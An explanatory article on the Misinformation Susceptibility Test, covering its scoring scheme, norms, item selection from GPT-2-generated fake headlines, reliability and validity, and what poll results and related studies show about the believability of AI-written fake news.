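# The Misinformation Susceptibility Test and its GPT-2-generated headlines

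## What the test measures and how it is scored

The Misinformation Susceptibility Test, or MIST, is a short psychological test of how well people tell real news headlines from false ones. In its standard form, the MIST-20, people read ten real headlines and ten false ones, mark each as real or fake, and get a point for every correct answer. Rakoen Maertens and Sander van der Linden of the University of Cambridge developed it with Friedrich Götz of the University of British Columbia and nine other researchers. They collected the real headlines from news agencies and research organisations, and used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to write the false ones. Their 2023 paper, *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, reported results from 8,504 people in the United States and the United Kingdom.

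Götz and his collaborators have given the test to more than 66,000 people in 24 countries, according to PANGEA Lab's *"Hot Paper" Spotlight* (2025), a notice from his research group. Other psychologists use it as a benchmark. *Development and validation of the Misinformation Susceptibility Self-Report (MiSS)* checks the results of a questionnaire, on which people rate their own susceptibility, against the MIST-20.

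Psychologists had been quizzing people on false news for years before the Misinformation Susceptibility Test, mostly with quizzes they made themselves. Some wrote headlines based on known manipulation techniques, while others took them from fact-checkers' databases. Some quizzes showed only text, and others showed headlines with a picture and a source. The mix of items also varied, from equal numbers of true and false headlines to no true ones. Researchers also disagreed about what counted as success. One team might judge a training course effective because people then rated false headlines as less reliable, and another because they rated true headlines as more reliable. Maertens and colleagues criticize scholars for unknowingly assuming that all these quizzes measured the same thing, when one could be measuring critical thinking and another political motivation.

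Suppose that people take a course and afterwards call more of the headlines in a quiz fake. If all the headlines are false, nobody can tell whether these people learned to spot false news or started to doubt everything they read. Van der Linden gave the remedy in a University of Cambridge press release, *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test*: "we need a unified way of measuring susceptibility to fake news."

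The average score on the MIST depends partly on the answer options. In a 2022 paper, *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes*, Jon Roozenbeek, Maertens and others gave the MIST headlines to Americans in eight versions, with about 330 people per version. One version had two answers, "real" and "fake"; the other seven had six- or seven-point scales for qualities such as accuracy and trustworthiness. After the researchers converted all the results to a range from 0 to 1, the two-answer version averaged 0.81 and the graded versions averaged between 0.68 and 0.72. Part of that gap must come from the scoring, since a hesitant right answer on a graded scale earns less than full marks.

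Everyone who takes the MIST sees only the text of each headline, with no source or picture, and may not look anything up. One of the real headlines is "Morocco's King Appoints Committee Chief to Fight Poverty and Inequality", and one of the false ones is "Certain Vaccines Are Loaded with Dangerous Chemicals and Toxins". The full test takes about two minutes. A shorter version, the MIST-8, has four headlines of each kind and takes less than a minute. The test's developers later used a different statistical method to put together a MIST-16. They chose an even split between real and false headlines, knowing that people mostly see real news in daily life, so that the test would measure the ability to recognize real news and the ability to recognize false news equally well.

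The test's developers chose two answers so that each response would be either right or wrong. Scores therefore depend heavily on the answer key. In Scientific American's *How Susceptible Are You to Misinformation?*, Magda Osman, a Cambridge researcher who had no part in the study, objected that some headlines are less clear-cut than the key suggests. One real headline describes Democrats as more supportive than Republicans of federal spending on science. Osman pointed out that a reader cannot tell whether this means voters or members of Congress, and that the answer may be different for each.

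### Five scores from twenty answers

A single total doesn't show how a person arrived at it, so the authors report five scores, in a scheme they call "Verification done". The name is a mnemonic that contains the letters V, r, f, d and n in that order.

Real news detection (r) is the number of real headlines that a person calls real, and fake news detection (f) is the number of fake headlines that a person calls fake. On the MIST-20, each ranges from 0 to 10. Veracity discernment (V = r + f) is what people usually mean by a MIST score. Distrust (d) is a tendency to call headlines fake, and naivety (n) is a tendency to call them real, regardless of which they are.

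Distrust is easy to confuse with fake news detection (f) because both can rise when a person answers "fake" more often. But f rises only when the extra "fake" answers are for false headlines, which leaves real news detection (r) unchanged. Answering "fake" to more true headlines lowers r without raising f.

Maertens and colleagues describe d and n in words in their article and leave the arithmetic to a scoring guide in the supplement. Their published numbers fit a simple rule: count the answers of one kind beyond half the items. A person who calls 13 of 20 headlines fake has a distrust score of 3 and a naivety score of 0. Since the number of "fake" answers on the MIST-20 is f + (10 − r), the rule comes down to

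d = f − r when f is larger, and otherwise 0;

n = r − f when r is larger, and otherwise 0.

This scoring rule is a reconstruction, but several figures support it. The authors' web version of the quiz combines the two biases into one number, from −10 for extreme distrust to +10 for extreme naivety. A user quoted in *Tagged for OEG Connect*, a thread on an open-education forum, got 9 real and 10 fake headlines right and received a −1, as the rule predicts. Classifying every headline correctly gives 0, according to spamandkimchi (2023), in *You are neither too skeptical nor too gullible*, a post on the discussion site MetaFilter. The changes measured in the authors' game study, described below, also match the rule to two decimal places. One pair of averages in the same study has the right size but the wrong sign, as if the labels for distrust and naivety had been swapped.

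If the rule is right, a person's r and f determine the other three scores, so d and n are ways of reading those two counts and add no new measurement. V reflects bias as well as skill, because it can be no higher than 20 minus the bias. For example, someone who calls 13 headlines fake must be wrong about at least three of them, because only ten are fake, and so cannot score above 17. The authors added d and n after developing the test, and the statistical checks on its structure cover only V, r and f.

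The distinction underlying these scores predates the MIST and does not depend on how the MIST calculates them. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily they give one answer rather than the other. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses it to separate "truth sensitivity" from "acceptance threshold". Truth sensitivity roughly corresponds to V, and acceptance threshold to d and n.

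### Two people with the same total

If Ann recognises 9 of the 10 fake headlines and 6 of the 10 real ones, and Ben recognises 6 of the fake and 9 of the real, both have V = 15. But Ann has called 13 headlines fake, including four real ones, so her distrust score is 3. Ben has called only 7 fake, so his naivety score is 3. Their totals alone would suggest that they are equally resistant to misinformation, although Ben believed four fake headlines and Ann believed one.

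Whether 15 is a good score depends on what other people get. Maertens and colleagues set norms using two quota samples, of 3,479 Americans and 1,227 Britons, each matched to the national population by age and gender. The median score is 14 out of 20 in the United States and 13 in the United Kingdom. The middle half of scores runs from 11 to 17 in the United States and from 11 to 16 in the United Kingdom. On the MIST-8, the median is 6 for Americans and 5 for Britons. The American sample dates from September 2020. Maertens and colleagues accept that the test, like an IQ test, may need updating as its headlines age.

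Ann and Ben are therefore slightly above the American median, between the 55th and 60th percentiles. Ann correctly identified 9 fake headlines, which puts her between the 60th and 75th percentiles for fake news detection, but only 6 real ones, which puts her between the 35th and 40th for real news detection. Ben is at about the 25th percentile for fake news and between the 80th and 85th for real news. The medians are 8 fake headlines and 7 real ones, so the typical American, like Ann, identifies more fake headlines than real ones, though by a smaller margin.

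A person who flips a coin for every headline will score about 10, and so will a person who calls all twenty fake or all twenty real. About a fifth of the American sample scored 10 or less. V alone does not distinguish these three response patterns, but the bias scores do. Calling every headline fake gives d = 10, calling every headline real gives n = 10, and guessing usually gives something near zero on both.

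Small differences between individuals' scores mean little. Maertens told Scientific American that someone with 18 out of 20 could in practice be as resilient as someone with 20, though a person with 20 is more likely than not to be better than one with 14. The same caution should apply to the biases, which the web quiz reports rather readily. The forum user with the −1 had marked only one real headline as fake, and the quiz page listed a possible tendency to be "a bit skeptical".

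### A hard case: the Bad News Game

The authors tried out the five scores on the *Bad News Game*, an intervention that two of them, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, had studied before. In this free browser game, players spend about 15 minutes in a simulated social network learning six common misinformation techniques. The game is based on psychological inoculation, the idea that exposing people to a weakened form of manipulation should help them resist manipulation later.

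Earlier evaluations used many false items but only a few real ones, so they provided little evidence on whether players who got better at spotting false news also got worse at recognizing real news. In this study, 421 American players took the MIST-8 before and after the game, in the spring and summer of 2020. The researchers expected all three detection scores to rise and both biases to fall.

| Score | Prediction | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
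|---|---|---|---|
| Veracity discernment (V) | rise | +0.11 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Real news detection (r) | rise | −0.17 | −0.26 to −0.08 |
| Fake news detection (f) | rise | +0.28 | 0.20 to 0.36 |
| Distrust (d) | fall | +0.31 | 0.22 to 0.40 |
| Naivety (n) | fall | −0.14 | −0.20 to −0.07 |

Players got better at recognising fake headlines and worse at recognising real ones. The gain in V is the improvement on fake headlines minus the decline on real ones, and it was not statistically significant (p = .072). All the changes were less than one headline.

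After the game, the average player called 0.45 more headlines fake, of which 0.28 were fake and 0.17 were real. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, if a group with little initial bias only becomes more willing to say "fake", about half of its extra "fake" verdicts will be right and its V will barely change. The players did somewhat better than that, which suggests some real learning, but the confidence interval for the change in V includes zero. An evaluation based only on fake headlines would have shown a clear success.

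The study also had no comparison group. Players saw the same eight headlines twice, so the effect of the game cannot be separated from the effect of seeing them again.

Maertens and colleagues offer a few explanations. The game mostly warns people about misinformation and spends little time on recognising real news. A gain in skill and a rise in distrust may have partly cancelled each other out, leaving an effect too small to detect in a sample of this size. Or 15 minutes of play may not be enough to change general susceptibility. They write that whether the game works depends on whether the aim is to make people less susceptible to misinformation or better at telling it from real news.

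The authors defend the game mainly by arguing that the MIST measures something broader than the game teaches. They say other studies show that players get better at detecting particular techniques, such as emotional or polarising language, and that a test tailored to those techniques would pick up an improvement that a general test can miss. This is a fair reply for V but is less convincing for r, because players could have become excellent at spotting emotional language and still have called more true headlines fake than before. The authors add, however, that other research does not always find this effect.

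The reply also points to a limit on the MIST's usefulness. The authors list evaluating interventions among its uses, and Maertens said in the University of Cambridge release that it would let researchers verify whether interventions work. But the article warns that MIST scores are so stable that the test may be poor at detecting small effects, and the effects of a short game are likely to be small.

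The researchers caution that they used the MIST-8, which is less precise than the MIST-20, and they recommend the longer version whenever there is time for it. In the American norm sample, the internal consistency of the answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.57 for the eight-item test and 0.76 for the twenty-item one. The researchers also note that the players were unusually good at the task before they played the game. More than half were under 30, 86% had at least some college education, and a player at the 25th percentile already got 6 of the 8 headlines right, compared with 4 in the general population. Many players could therefore improve by at most two headlines, and people who start with lower scores might respond to the game differently.

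## How GPT-2 wrote the false headlines and how twenty items were chosen

Researchers usually either collect false headlines for a test or write their own, and both methods have drawbacks. Collected headlines are realistic, but some participants will have seen them before, and anyone who remembers a fact-check can answer correctly without judging the headline. Participants may also recognise a famous false story as one their political side believes or mocks, and answer out of loyalty. Headlines that experts invent avoid much of this, but they may be less like the false news people see in daily life. Maertens and colleagues hoped to combine the advantages of both methods by having a language model write the headlines.

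Nobody had seen GPT-2's headlines before, but many people had already come across the claims in them. Rumours about toxic vaccines, for example, are much older than the test. Nobody had shared these headlines as news either, so the case for their realism is that GPT-2 had learned to write from a great deal of human text. According to the University of Cambridge release, the researchers used AI to create the headlines "in an unbiased way". That claim is too strong, because people chose both the examples that GPT-2 imitated and the headlines for the test.

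### The model and its examples

GPT-2 predicts how a piece of text will continue. It has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and OpenAI trained it on eight million pages of text. Unlike ChatGPT, which OpenAI built later, GPT-2 was not designed to follow instructions, so a user who wants headlines from it has to show it examples.

The researchers took their examples from five sets of psychological test items. Three of these measure belief in conspiracy theories: the Belief in Conspiracy Theories Inventory, the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs scale and a group of questions about specific conspiracies. The Bullshit Receptivity scale measures how profound people find grand-sounding but meaningless sentences. The last set, DEPICT, contains deceptive headlines based on six manipulation techniques, such as emotional language, polarisation and trolling.

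GPT-2 returned thousands of headlines, and the researchers removed duplicates and clearly irrelevant ones. They wanted 100 good items but aimed for at least 300 because the method was new. The final test includes "Government Officials Have Manipulated Stock Prices to Hide Scandals", "New Study: Clear Relationship Between Eye Color and Intelligence" and "Ebola Virus 'Caused by US Nuclear Weapons Testing', New Study Says". Four of its ten false headlines mention the government. Maertens and colleagues trace this to the examples, which were full of governments, viruses and manipulation.

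The developers have described the procedure in two ways. In the article, they write that they asked GPT-2 for a list of fake news items "inspired by" the examples. Van der Linden wrote in WIRED in January 2024 that they had trained the model on conspiracy theories. These could be different methods. A user can put examples into the model's input and have it continue the list, which leaves the model unchanged, or train it further on the examples, which changes its parameters. The article's wording suggests the first method, but the tutorials it recommends for setting up GPT-2 include one on training the model on books, so van der Linden may well be right about the method. His description of the material is too narrow, since the examples also included deceptive headlines and meaningless statements that sound profound. On either account, researchers steered GPT-2 towards misinformation, so the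 headlines are little evidence of what it would write without such steering.

The Cambridge release mistakenly names the model as "ChatGPT version 2", which never existed. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, more than two years after the first participants sorted GPT-2's headlines in April 2020.

Writing test items by hand is slow and expensive, and psychologists had tried to automate it long before GPT-2. Early methods mostly produced near-copies of an existing question. Götz, Maertens and colleagues described a more flexible approach in *Let the algorithm speak* (2023), a tutorial for psychologists. Their Psychometric Item Generator is a free tool that runs GPT-2 in an online notebook on Google's computers, so users don't need a powerful computer of their own. They demonstrated it twice and tested the results on Canadian samples.

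Headlines in the MIST must be definitely true or definitely false, unlike questions about personality, which have to be clear and relevant but have no right answer. A language model that makes up headlines could produce a true one by accident.

### From 413 headlines to 100

The developers counted a headline as fake if GPT-2 had written it and as real if a trusted outlet had published it. To find trusted outlets, they used Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources for accuracy and political slant, and picked sources with the best ratings on both. These were Pew Research, Gallup, MapLight, the Associated Press, World Press Review, Reuters, Africa Check and JStor Daily. World Press Review, MapLight and JStor Daily have since lost their top ratings, and the website now places them left of centre. Seven of the ten real headlines in the MIST-20 report the results of opinion surveys,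 as expected with Pew and Gallup among the sources.

The real and false headlines made a pool of 413. Four misinformation researchers, from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, independently sorted them into real and fake. The developers kept the 289 headlines that at least three of the four classified correctly. They allowed one wrong answer because they thought experts might have biases too. This step removed every GPT-2 headline that two or more of the experts mistook for real, so the test may be missing some of the most convincing ones.

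A second panel cut the 289 headlines to 100, of which 44 were fake and 56 real. The panel consisted of the two people who had generated the items and a third expert who had never seen them, and a headline needed approval from two of the three. Their screening was imperfect and let through two versions of a claim that shark fins are the most important source of protein for the world's poor.

### Choosing the final twenty

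In April 2020 the researchers recruited 452 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They excluded some participants for reasons such as incomplete answers and failed attention checks, which left 409 people with an average age of 33. Each had sorted all 100 headlines.

The researchers first checked whether people who did well on other headlines of the same kind also did better on each particular headline. If people who recognise most false headlines do no better than anyone else on one of them, it is a poor measure of that ability. The researchers removed 43 headlines with this check and two more with a related one. They found no headline that men and women, or liberals and conservatives, of equal ability had different chances of getting right, although a sample of 409 people is small for detecting slight differences.

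To choose among the remaining 55, they used item response theory, which relates a person's ability to the chance of a correct answer:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability that a person classifies the headline correctly, and exp is the exponential function. The other symbols are:

- θ (theta), the person's ability, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. For a false headline, this means the ability to detect fake news.
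- b, the difficulty of the headline, on the same scale as θ.
- a, its discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises with ability around b.
- c, the chance of a correct answer by guessing. With two possible answers, the researchers fixed it at 0.5.

When a person's ability equals the difficulty of the headline, the formula gives a 75% chance of a correct answer, halfway between guessing and certainty. The headline about stock prices is the hardest in the test, with a = 3.50 and b = 0.53. For a person of average ability, a(θ − b) is 3.50 × (0 − 0.53) = −1.855. The fraction is then 0.5 / (1 + 6.39), or about 0.07, and adding 0.5 for guessing gives 57%. For a person one standard deviation above average, the chance is 92%. The table compares this headline with two easier ones.

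| False headline | a | b | Ability one SD below average | Average ability | Ability one SD above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials manipulated stock prices | 3.50 | 0.53 | 50% | 57% | 92% |
| Certain vaccines contain toxins | 2.57 | −0.45 | 60% | 88% | 99% |
| Officials manipulated the weather | 2.86 | −1.30 | 85% | 99% | over 99% |

The stock-price headline separates good readers from average ones, but not average readers from poor ones, because both of those groups are more or less guessing. The weather headline separates average readers from poor ones, but not from good ones. A test therefore needs headlines of varying difficulty. The developers looked for headlines on a variety of topics, with a discrimination of at least 2 and difficulties between −0.5 and 0.5.

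All twenty headlines meet the standard for discrimination, but seven fall outside the range for difficulty, mostly because they are too easy. Eight of the ten false headlines have a difficulty below zero, so the test is better at telling weak readers from average ones than at ranking strong ones. "Average" here means the average of the 409 participants, who got a mean of 15.7 of the 20 final headlines right. The mean in the later American norm sample was 14, so the general public would find each headline somewhat harder than the difficulties in the table imply.

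Some of the estimates look unreliable. The real headline "Global Warming Age Gap: Younger Americans Most Worried" has a discrimination of 8.59, so the chance of judging it correctly jumps from 52% for someone one standard deviation below average ability to almost 100% for someone of average ability. Such an extreme value may be partly due to chance in a sample of this size. The model also assumes that nobody does worse than a coin flip, so it can't represent a firm believer in a conspiracy theory, who might well call every headline about it real.

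### How reliable the scores are

When developers use a set of answers to pick the best test items, some of those items may have done well only by luck. So Maertens and colleagues tried the test on new people, in two American and two British quota samples totaling 6,461 participants.

The researchers measured internal consistency with McDonald's omega, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from what the items have in common rather than from noise. Omega ranged from 0.70 to 0.81 for the MIST-20 and from 0.55 to 0.62 for the MIST-8. Psychologists often ask for at least 0.70, which only the MIST-20 reached, though a test of eight items can hardly be expected to do much better. In the original sample, where omega was 0.79 and the standard deviation of scores was 3.35, the typical error of a MIST-20 score works out to about 1.5 headlines. That fits Maertens's warning against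 reading much into the difference between an 18 and a 20.

The researchers also invited the original participants back after eight months, and 225 of the 409 took the MIST-20. Their two scores correlated at 0.58, so the earlier score accounts for only about a third of the variation in the later one, although the article elsewhere describes the test as having "high stability". Part of the change must be measurement error. Correcting for it in the usual way raises the correlation to about 0.73, which suggests that the ability is fairly stable but not fixed. The researchers expect the true figure to be higher than 0.58 for another reason: participants had sorted 100 headlines the first time and only 20 the second, with slightly different instructions.

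### Whether the test measures susceptibility to misinformation

Because a reliable test can still measure the wrong thing, researchers usually check whether people who do well on it also do well on similar tasks. In the original sample, MIST-20 scores correlated at 0.58 with a task in which people judged 30 true and false headlines about COVID-19, and at 0.50 with DEPICT. In the American norm sample, people with higher scores tended to believe fewer myths about COVID-19 (a correlation of −0.51).

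The result for DEPICT is weaker evidence than it seems, because DEPICT was one of the five sources of examples for GPT-2, so some resemblance between the two tests was expected. The COVID-19 task does not have this problem. Three older questionnaires, on conspiracy thinking, receptivity to bullshit and the habit of reflecting before answering, together explained 19% of the variation in people's results on that task, and adding the MIST raised this to 37%. Part of the gain may come from the fact that both the MIST and the COVID-19 task ask people to judge headlines.

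In a sample of 510 Americans, the researchers compared the MIST-20 with items from their work on *Go Viral!*, a game about COVID-19 misinformation. They had predicted a correlation between 0.50 and 0.80 but found 0.26, which they call surprising and do not explain. The questionnaires on conspiracy thinking and bullshit were even worse at predicting the *Go Viral!* answers, so the low correlation may be partly due to the *Go Viral!* items. Still, the result is a reason for caution about treating the MIST as a measure of susceptibility to misinformation in general.

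The test might also reward people simply for following the news. A reader who knew about Hyatt's plan to remove small bottles from its hotel bathrooms could recognise the real headline about it without any skill at judging news. In a separate sample of 2,220 Americans, however, news consumption correlated with MIST scores at only 0.22. Accounting for news consumption barely changed how well the MIST predicted people's ability to recognise manipulative social media posts.

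Outside the original study, scores on the MiSS self-rating questionnaire correlated at 0.52 to 0.64 with the MIST-20 and with tasks on political and health claims.

### Two abilities and four clusters

The total score, V, treats recognising real news and recognising fake news as parts of one general ability. To test this, the researchers compared a statistical model in which the two are unrelated with one in which a general ability links them. In the American norm sample, the linked model fit the MIST-20 answers better, but only slightly (p = .021). Even a very weak link would be detectable in a sample that large, so this result implies that the two abilities were almost unrelated. The link was clearer in both British samples and not statistically significant in the smaller American sample.

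How well a person spots fake headlines is a poor guide to how well they recognise real ones. The researchers had expected something like this, and their explanation is plausible. Skill raises both scores, while a readiness to say "fake" raises the score for fake headlines and lowers the score for real ones, so the two effects can cancel out.

The picture became more complicated when the team analysed the 100 headlines with exploratory graph analysis, a method that Hudson Golino, one of the test's developers, had helped to create. The method draws a network in which each headline is a point. It links two headlines if people's answers to them tend to go together, after allowing for their answers to all the others, and then looks for clusters. If the test measured two abilities and nothing else, there should be one cluster of real headlines and one of fake ones. The researchers found two of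 each:

- real headlines about general American and international news, such as hotel bathrooms and the US Hispanic population
- real headlines about mostly political topics, such as abortion and athletes who speak out on politics
- false headlines that attack climate science or left-wingers
- false headlines about conspiracies, many of them involving the government

So a person who dismisses a conspiracy theory about the Kennedy assassination may still believe that left-wingers lie to get better grades.

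When the researchers first repeated the analysis on 500 simulated datasets, 40% of the headlines often landed in a different cluster. Over several rounds, they removed the unstable headlines and those with weak links until they had 16 that almost always stayed in the same cluster, which became the MIST-16. For these headlines, four clusters described the answers clearly better than two (0.97 against 0.91 on a common index of fit, where 1 is best). The MIST-20 most often split into three clusters, but three fit only slightly better than two (0.963 against 0.955).

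The four clusters reappeared when 1,213 other Americans took the MIST-16 in November 2022, but only with a version of the method that looks for smaller groups within larger ones. The standard version found two clusters, real and fake headlines. Both results can be right if each of the two broad abilities contains two narrower ones, which is how the authors interpret them.

In the original sample, the MIST-16 and the MIST-20 correlated at 0.81, a figure raised by the five headlines they share. The MIST-16 has a tidier structure, but the published norms and comparisons with other tests are for the MIST-20. The authors assume the comparisons would be similar for the MIST-16. They posted a second version of their preprint under the same title in January 2026, and the University of Oxford's record of it lists no changes to the test.

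Golino has continued to combine language models with network analysis. Russell-Lasalandra and Golino (2026) had several models write personality questions from different kinds of prompts, then used network methods to remove the poor questions.

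## What the answers show about how believable AI-written fake news is

GPT-2 wrote all the false headlines in the MIST, so people's answers might also help assess three claims about AI-written fake news. The first is that a language model can write false headlines that some people take for real. The second is that AI-written fakes are as believable as human-written ones. The third, and most serious, is that AI-written fakes change what people believe, and perhaps how they vote or whether they get vaccinated.

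A poll can show that some people mistake AI-written headlines for real ones. Researchers need human-written fakes for comparison to show that the AI-written ones are as believable. To show that AI-written headlines change beliefs, they need to compare people who have read them with people who have not.

### The argument from the poll

In his January 2024 WIRED essay, van der Linden wrote that GPT-2 had produced thousands of plausible-sounding fake stories. When his team tested Americans on them, he reported, 41% thought the vaccine headline was true and 46% believed the one about stock prices. He also cited a study in which GPT-3, the next model in the series, wrote more compelling disinformation than people did. He predicted that AI-generated misinformation would play a part in that year's elections and that voters probably wouldn't notice. In the University of Cambridge release, Maertens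 had already called the speed at which GPT-2 produced fake headlines "eye-opening and alarming".

GPT-2 was free and, by 2024, long out of date. Given some examples, it generated headlines that nearly half of a national sample took for real. A propagandist could generate headlines the same way, discard the unconvincing ones and publish the rest at almost no cost. Newer models write much better than GPT-2, so the problem should be worse now.

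The percentages come from a survey of 1,516 adult citizens that the polling company YouGov ran in April 2023. YouGov slightly reworded three of the test's headlines, but none of the false ones. Its published tables, *Misinformation Susceptibility* (2023), also give 46%, but they give 42% instead of 41% for the vaccine headline, a difference that doesn't affect the argument.

| False headline (shortened) | Called real | Called fake | Difference in points |
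|---|---|---|---|
| Officials manipulated stock prices to hide scandals | 46% | 54% | 8 |
| Government manipulates public's view of genetic engineering | 46% | 54% | 8 |
| Left-wingers more likely to lie for a higher salary | 43% | 57% | 14 |
| Certain vaccines contain dangerous chemicals and toxins | 42% | 58% | 16 |
| Left-wing extremism does more damage than terrorism | 41% | 59% | 18 |
| Military-industrial complex and oil companies control the media | 30% | 70% | 40 |
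| Eye color related to intelligence | 28% | 72% | 44 |
| Government spreads disease through airwaves and food | 24% | 76% | 52 |
| Officials manipulated the weather to cause storms | 20% | 80% | 60 |
| US nuclear tests caused Ebola | 19% | 81% | 62 |

Both of van der Linden's examples come from the more convincing half of the table. On average, 34% of respondents called a false headline real, about half the 69% average for the ten genuine headlines, which ranged from 61% to 80%. Even the least believed genuine headline, about attitudes toward the EU, scored 15 percentage points higher than the most believed false one.

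### Belief or guesswork

YouGov asked people to sort each headline as "Fake News" or "Real News", and warned them that some might look credible or obviously false but belong in the opposite category. A person could reasonably suspect a trick and call a headline real without believing it. The essay nevertheless treats a "real" answer as a sign that the person thought the headline was true.

With two possible answers, someone who has no idea will be right half the time. The Cambridge release reports that Americans classified 65% of the headlines correctly. If people know the answer for a share k of the headlines and guess the rest, then

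k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.65

and k is 0.30. In other words, the average person knew the answer for six of the twenty headlines, guessed the other fourteen and got seven of those right. The 65% itself seems to come from YouGov's rounded average of 13 correct answers. The rates for the individual headlines average 68%, which would raise k to about 0.36.

A false headline is slightly more complicated, because some people may actually believe it. Suppose that a share k of people know it is fake, a share b believe it is real, and the others guess, half of them each way. Then:

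share who call it fake = k + (1 − k − b)/2

share who call it real = b + (1 − k − b)/2

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves k − b, which is the last column of the table. For the stock-price headline it is 8 points. That would be the result if 8% of people knew the headline was fake, 92% guessed and nobody believed it, but also if 54% knew, 46% believed it and nobody guessed. The poll can't distinguish between these cases, so under this model the share of real believers could be anything from zero to 46%.

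The share of people who believed a headline is unlikely to be zero for every headline. Among Republicans, 60% called the headline about genetic engineering real, more than the 50% that guessing would produce. If people who guess are equally likely to choose either answer, the share of Republicans who believed the headline must be 20 points higher than the share who knew it was fake. At least a fifth of Republicans therefore believed it, or about 6% of all respondents. Some people tend to say "fake" when they are unsure, and if most do, the number of believers must be higher.

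A "not sure" option would have helped. YouGov offered one for other questions in the same survey, but the MIST requires a choice, so people who are uncertain have to count as either believers or sceptics. Health pollsters often record uncertainty. For example, KFF (2023), a health policy organization, said its earlier surveys had found that large shares of the public believed or were uncertain about false claims on COVID-19 vaccines and treatments.

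The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Vaccine Confidence Falls as Belief in Health Misinformation Grows* (2023) provides an outside check on the vaccine headline. It reports that in October 2023, six months after the YouGov poll, 16% of American adults did not think the vaccines approved in the country were safe, while 71% did. If 16% of YouGov's respondents had believed the headline, 32% had known it was fake and 52% had guessed, 42% would have called it real, as in the poll. This is only an illustration, because someone can think approved vaccines are safe in general and still suspect that "certain" vaccines are not. But it shows how a figure of 42% could arise from a much smaller number of convinced people.

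### How much of the credit belongs to GPT-2

People selected the final ten headlines from thousands that GPT-2 wrote. During the test's development, members of the public judged only 44 of them, after experts had screened them, so the results don't show how believable a typical GPT-2 headline was. The developers chose the final ten to separate people who judge headlines well from those who judge them poorly, so these are not GPT-2's most believable headlines either. Some of the fakes that the expert panel rejected because they fooled its own members might have fooled more than 46% of the public.

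Propagandists can also pick the best headlines from a long list, so the need for selection does not count against the claim that GPT-2 can write headlines that people take for real. GPT-2 wrote thousands of headlines in seconds, but the need for selection suggests that not all of them were this believable, and several experts spent far longer deciding which to keep.

A second difficulty is that the headlines may owe their plausibility to the conspiracy theories and deceptive headlines that GPT-2 imitated. YouGov points out that the two fakes that fooled the most people both play on distrust of government. People who already suspect officials of rigging markets need little persuading to believe the stock-price headline. That headline also names no country, official or date, so a reader might well think that something like it must have happened somewhere.

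But a familiar theme is not enough on its own. The headlines about the government spreading disease and manipulating the weather play on the same distrust, yet only 24% and 20% of people called them real. Slightly more people, 28%, called the headline about eye color and intelligence real, though it has nothing to do with government. The MIST contains no human-written fakes, so it cannot show how believable AI-written ones are by comparison. Researchers could have measured how much the wording contributes by having people write headlines making the same claims and comparing the two sets.

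### Spotting falsehoods or spotting machine text

GPT-2 wrote every fake headline in the MIST, and people wrote every real one. Someone who can reliably tell machine-written text from human writing could therefore get a perfect score without knowing anything about the news. A person who calls a fake headline real may have missed that it was false, that a machine wrote it, or both.

This is probably a small problem for the MIST as a test of people. Those who did well on the MIST also tended to do well on the COVID-19 task, in which the false claims came from people, so the skill can't consist mainly of recognising GPT-2's style. YouGov's question also didn't mention AI, so respondents had no particular reason to look for signs of AI writing. It is a bigger problem for conclusions about AI, because the answers cannot show whether being written by AI made a headline more or less convincing.

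The same weakness affects *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), which compared true news and AI-generated fake news about South Africa. South Africans were better than other participants at recognising true stories and worse at recognising fakes. The study's explanation is that South Africans relied on what they knew about the country, while other participants paid more attention to structure and style. A simpler explanation is that South Africans were readier to call any story about their country true, which would raise their score on true stories and lower it on fakes. Even if the study's explanation is right, the design can't separate difficulty recognising false stories from difficulty recognising AI-written ones.

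### Studies that compare AI and human writing

Political scientists were comparing GPT-2's writing with journalism at about the time the MIST's developers were using it to write headlines. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) ran three experiments for *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*. The first compared AI-generated texts with an original news story, the second examined the effect of partisanship, and the third compared versions of GPT-2 with 345 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which continued a story from one or two sentences. The researchers concluded that people were largely unable to tell AI-generated text from human writing.

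Readers did not always find GPT-2 articles as credible as genuine ones. In one group, 72% found a GPT-2 article credible, compared with 83% for a genuine one, according to *Readers Beware* (2019), a press report on Kreps's research. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* describes people who noticed errors of grammar or fact but still concluded that the stories were authentic.

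These results are better evidence than the MIST that people can take GPT-2's writing for real news, because the experiments included human-written text. They don't show that AI-written fakes are as believable as human-written fakes, because they compared GPT-2's text with genuine journalism. GPT-2 also relied on a person for the main fabrication. Majalla's *Not Your Father's Bots*, a reprint of an essay by Kreps and McCain, describes how a person writes the opening, which contains the fabrication, and the machine adds enough believable text to support it. The essay's example was a series of articles about the seizure of a North Korean ship.

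In *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024) directly compared fake news written by people and by GPT-4. They showed 988 Americans twenty false claims about COVID-19 in random order, ten from each source. Participants did not know that all the claims were false or that a machine had written half of them. They rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 4 and said whether they would share it on social media. They judged the AI-written claims less accurate than the human-written ones but were about equally willing to share both.

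The experiment is evidence against the claim that AI-written fakes are as believable as human-written ones, but the comparison was uneven. The human-written claims came from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact and from an earlier study of COVID-19 misinformation. Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that have already spread, so most of these had already proved successful, and some participants had probably seen them before. GPT-4 was instructed only to write an incorrect statement about COVID-19, whereas a propagandist would also ask for it to be convincing. One of the statements it produced was "The coronavirus only spreads in cold weather or places with low humidity."

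However, Bashardoust and colleagues also cite an experiment by Spitale and colleagues on social media posts as evidence that AI-written content can disinform more effectively than human-written content. This is the GPT-3 study that van der Linden mentioned in WIRED, and it supports his view far more directly than the MIST does because it compared false posts written by AI and humans. Together, the two experiments suggest that the result depends heavily on which human-written fakes researchers choose and what they ask the model to write.

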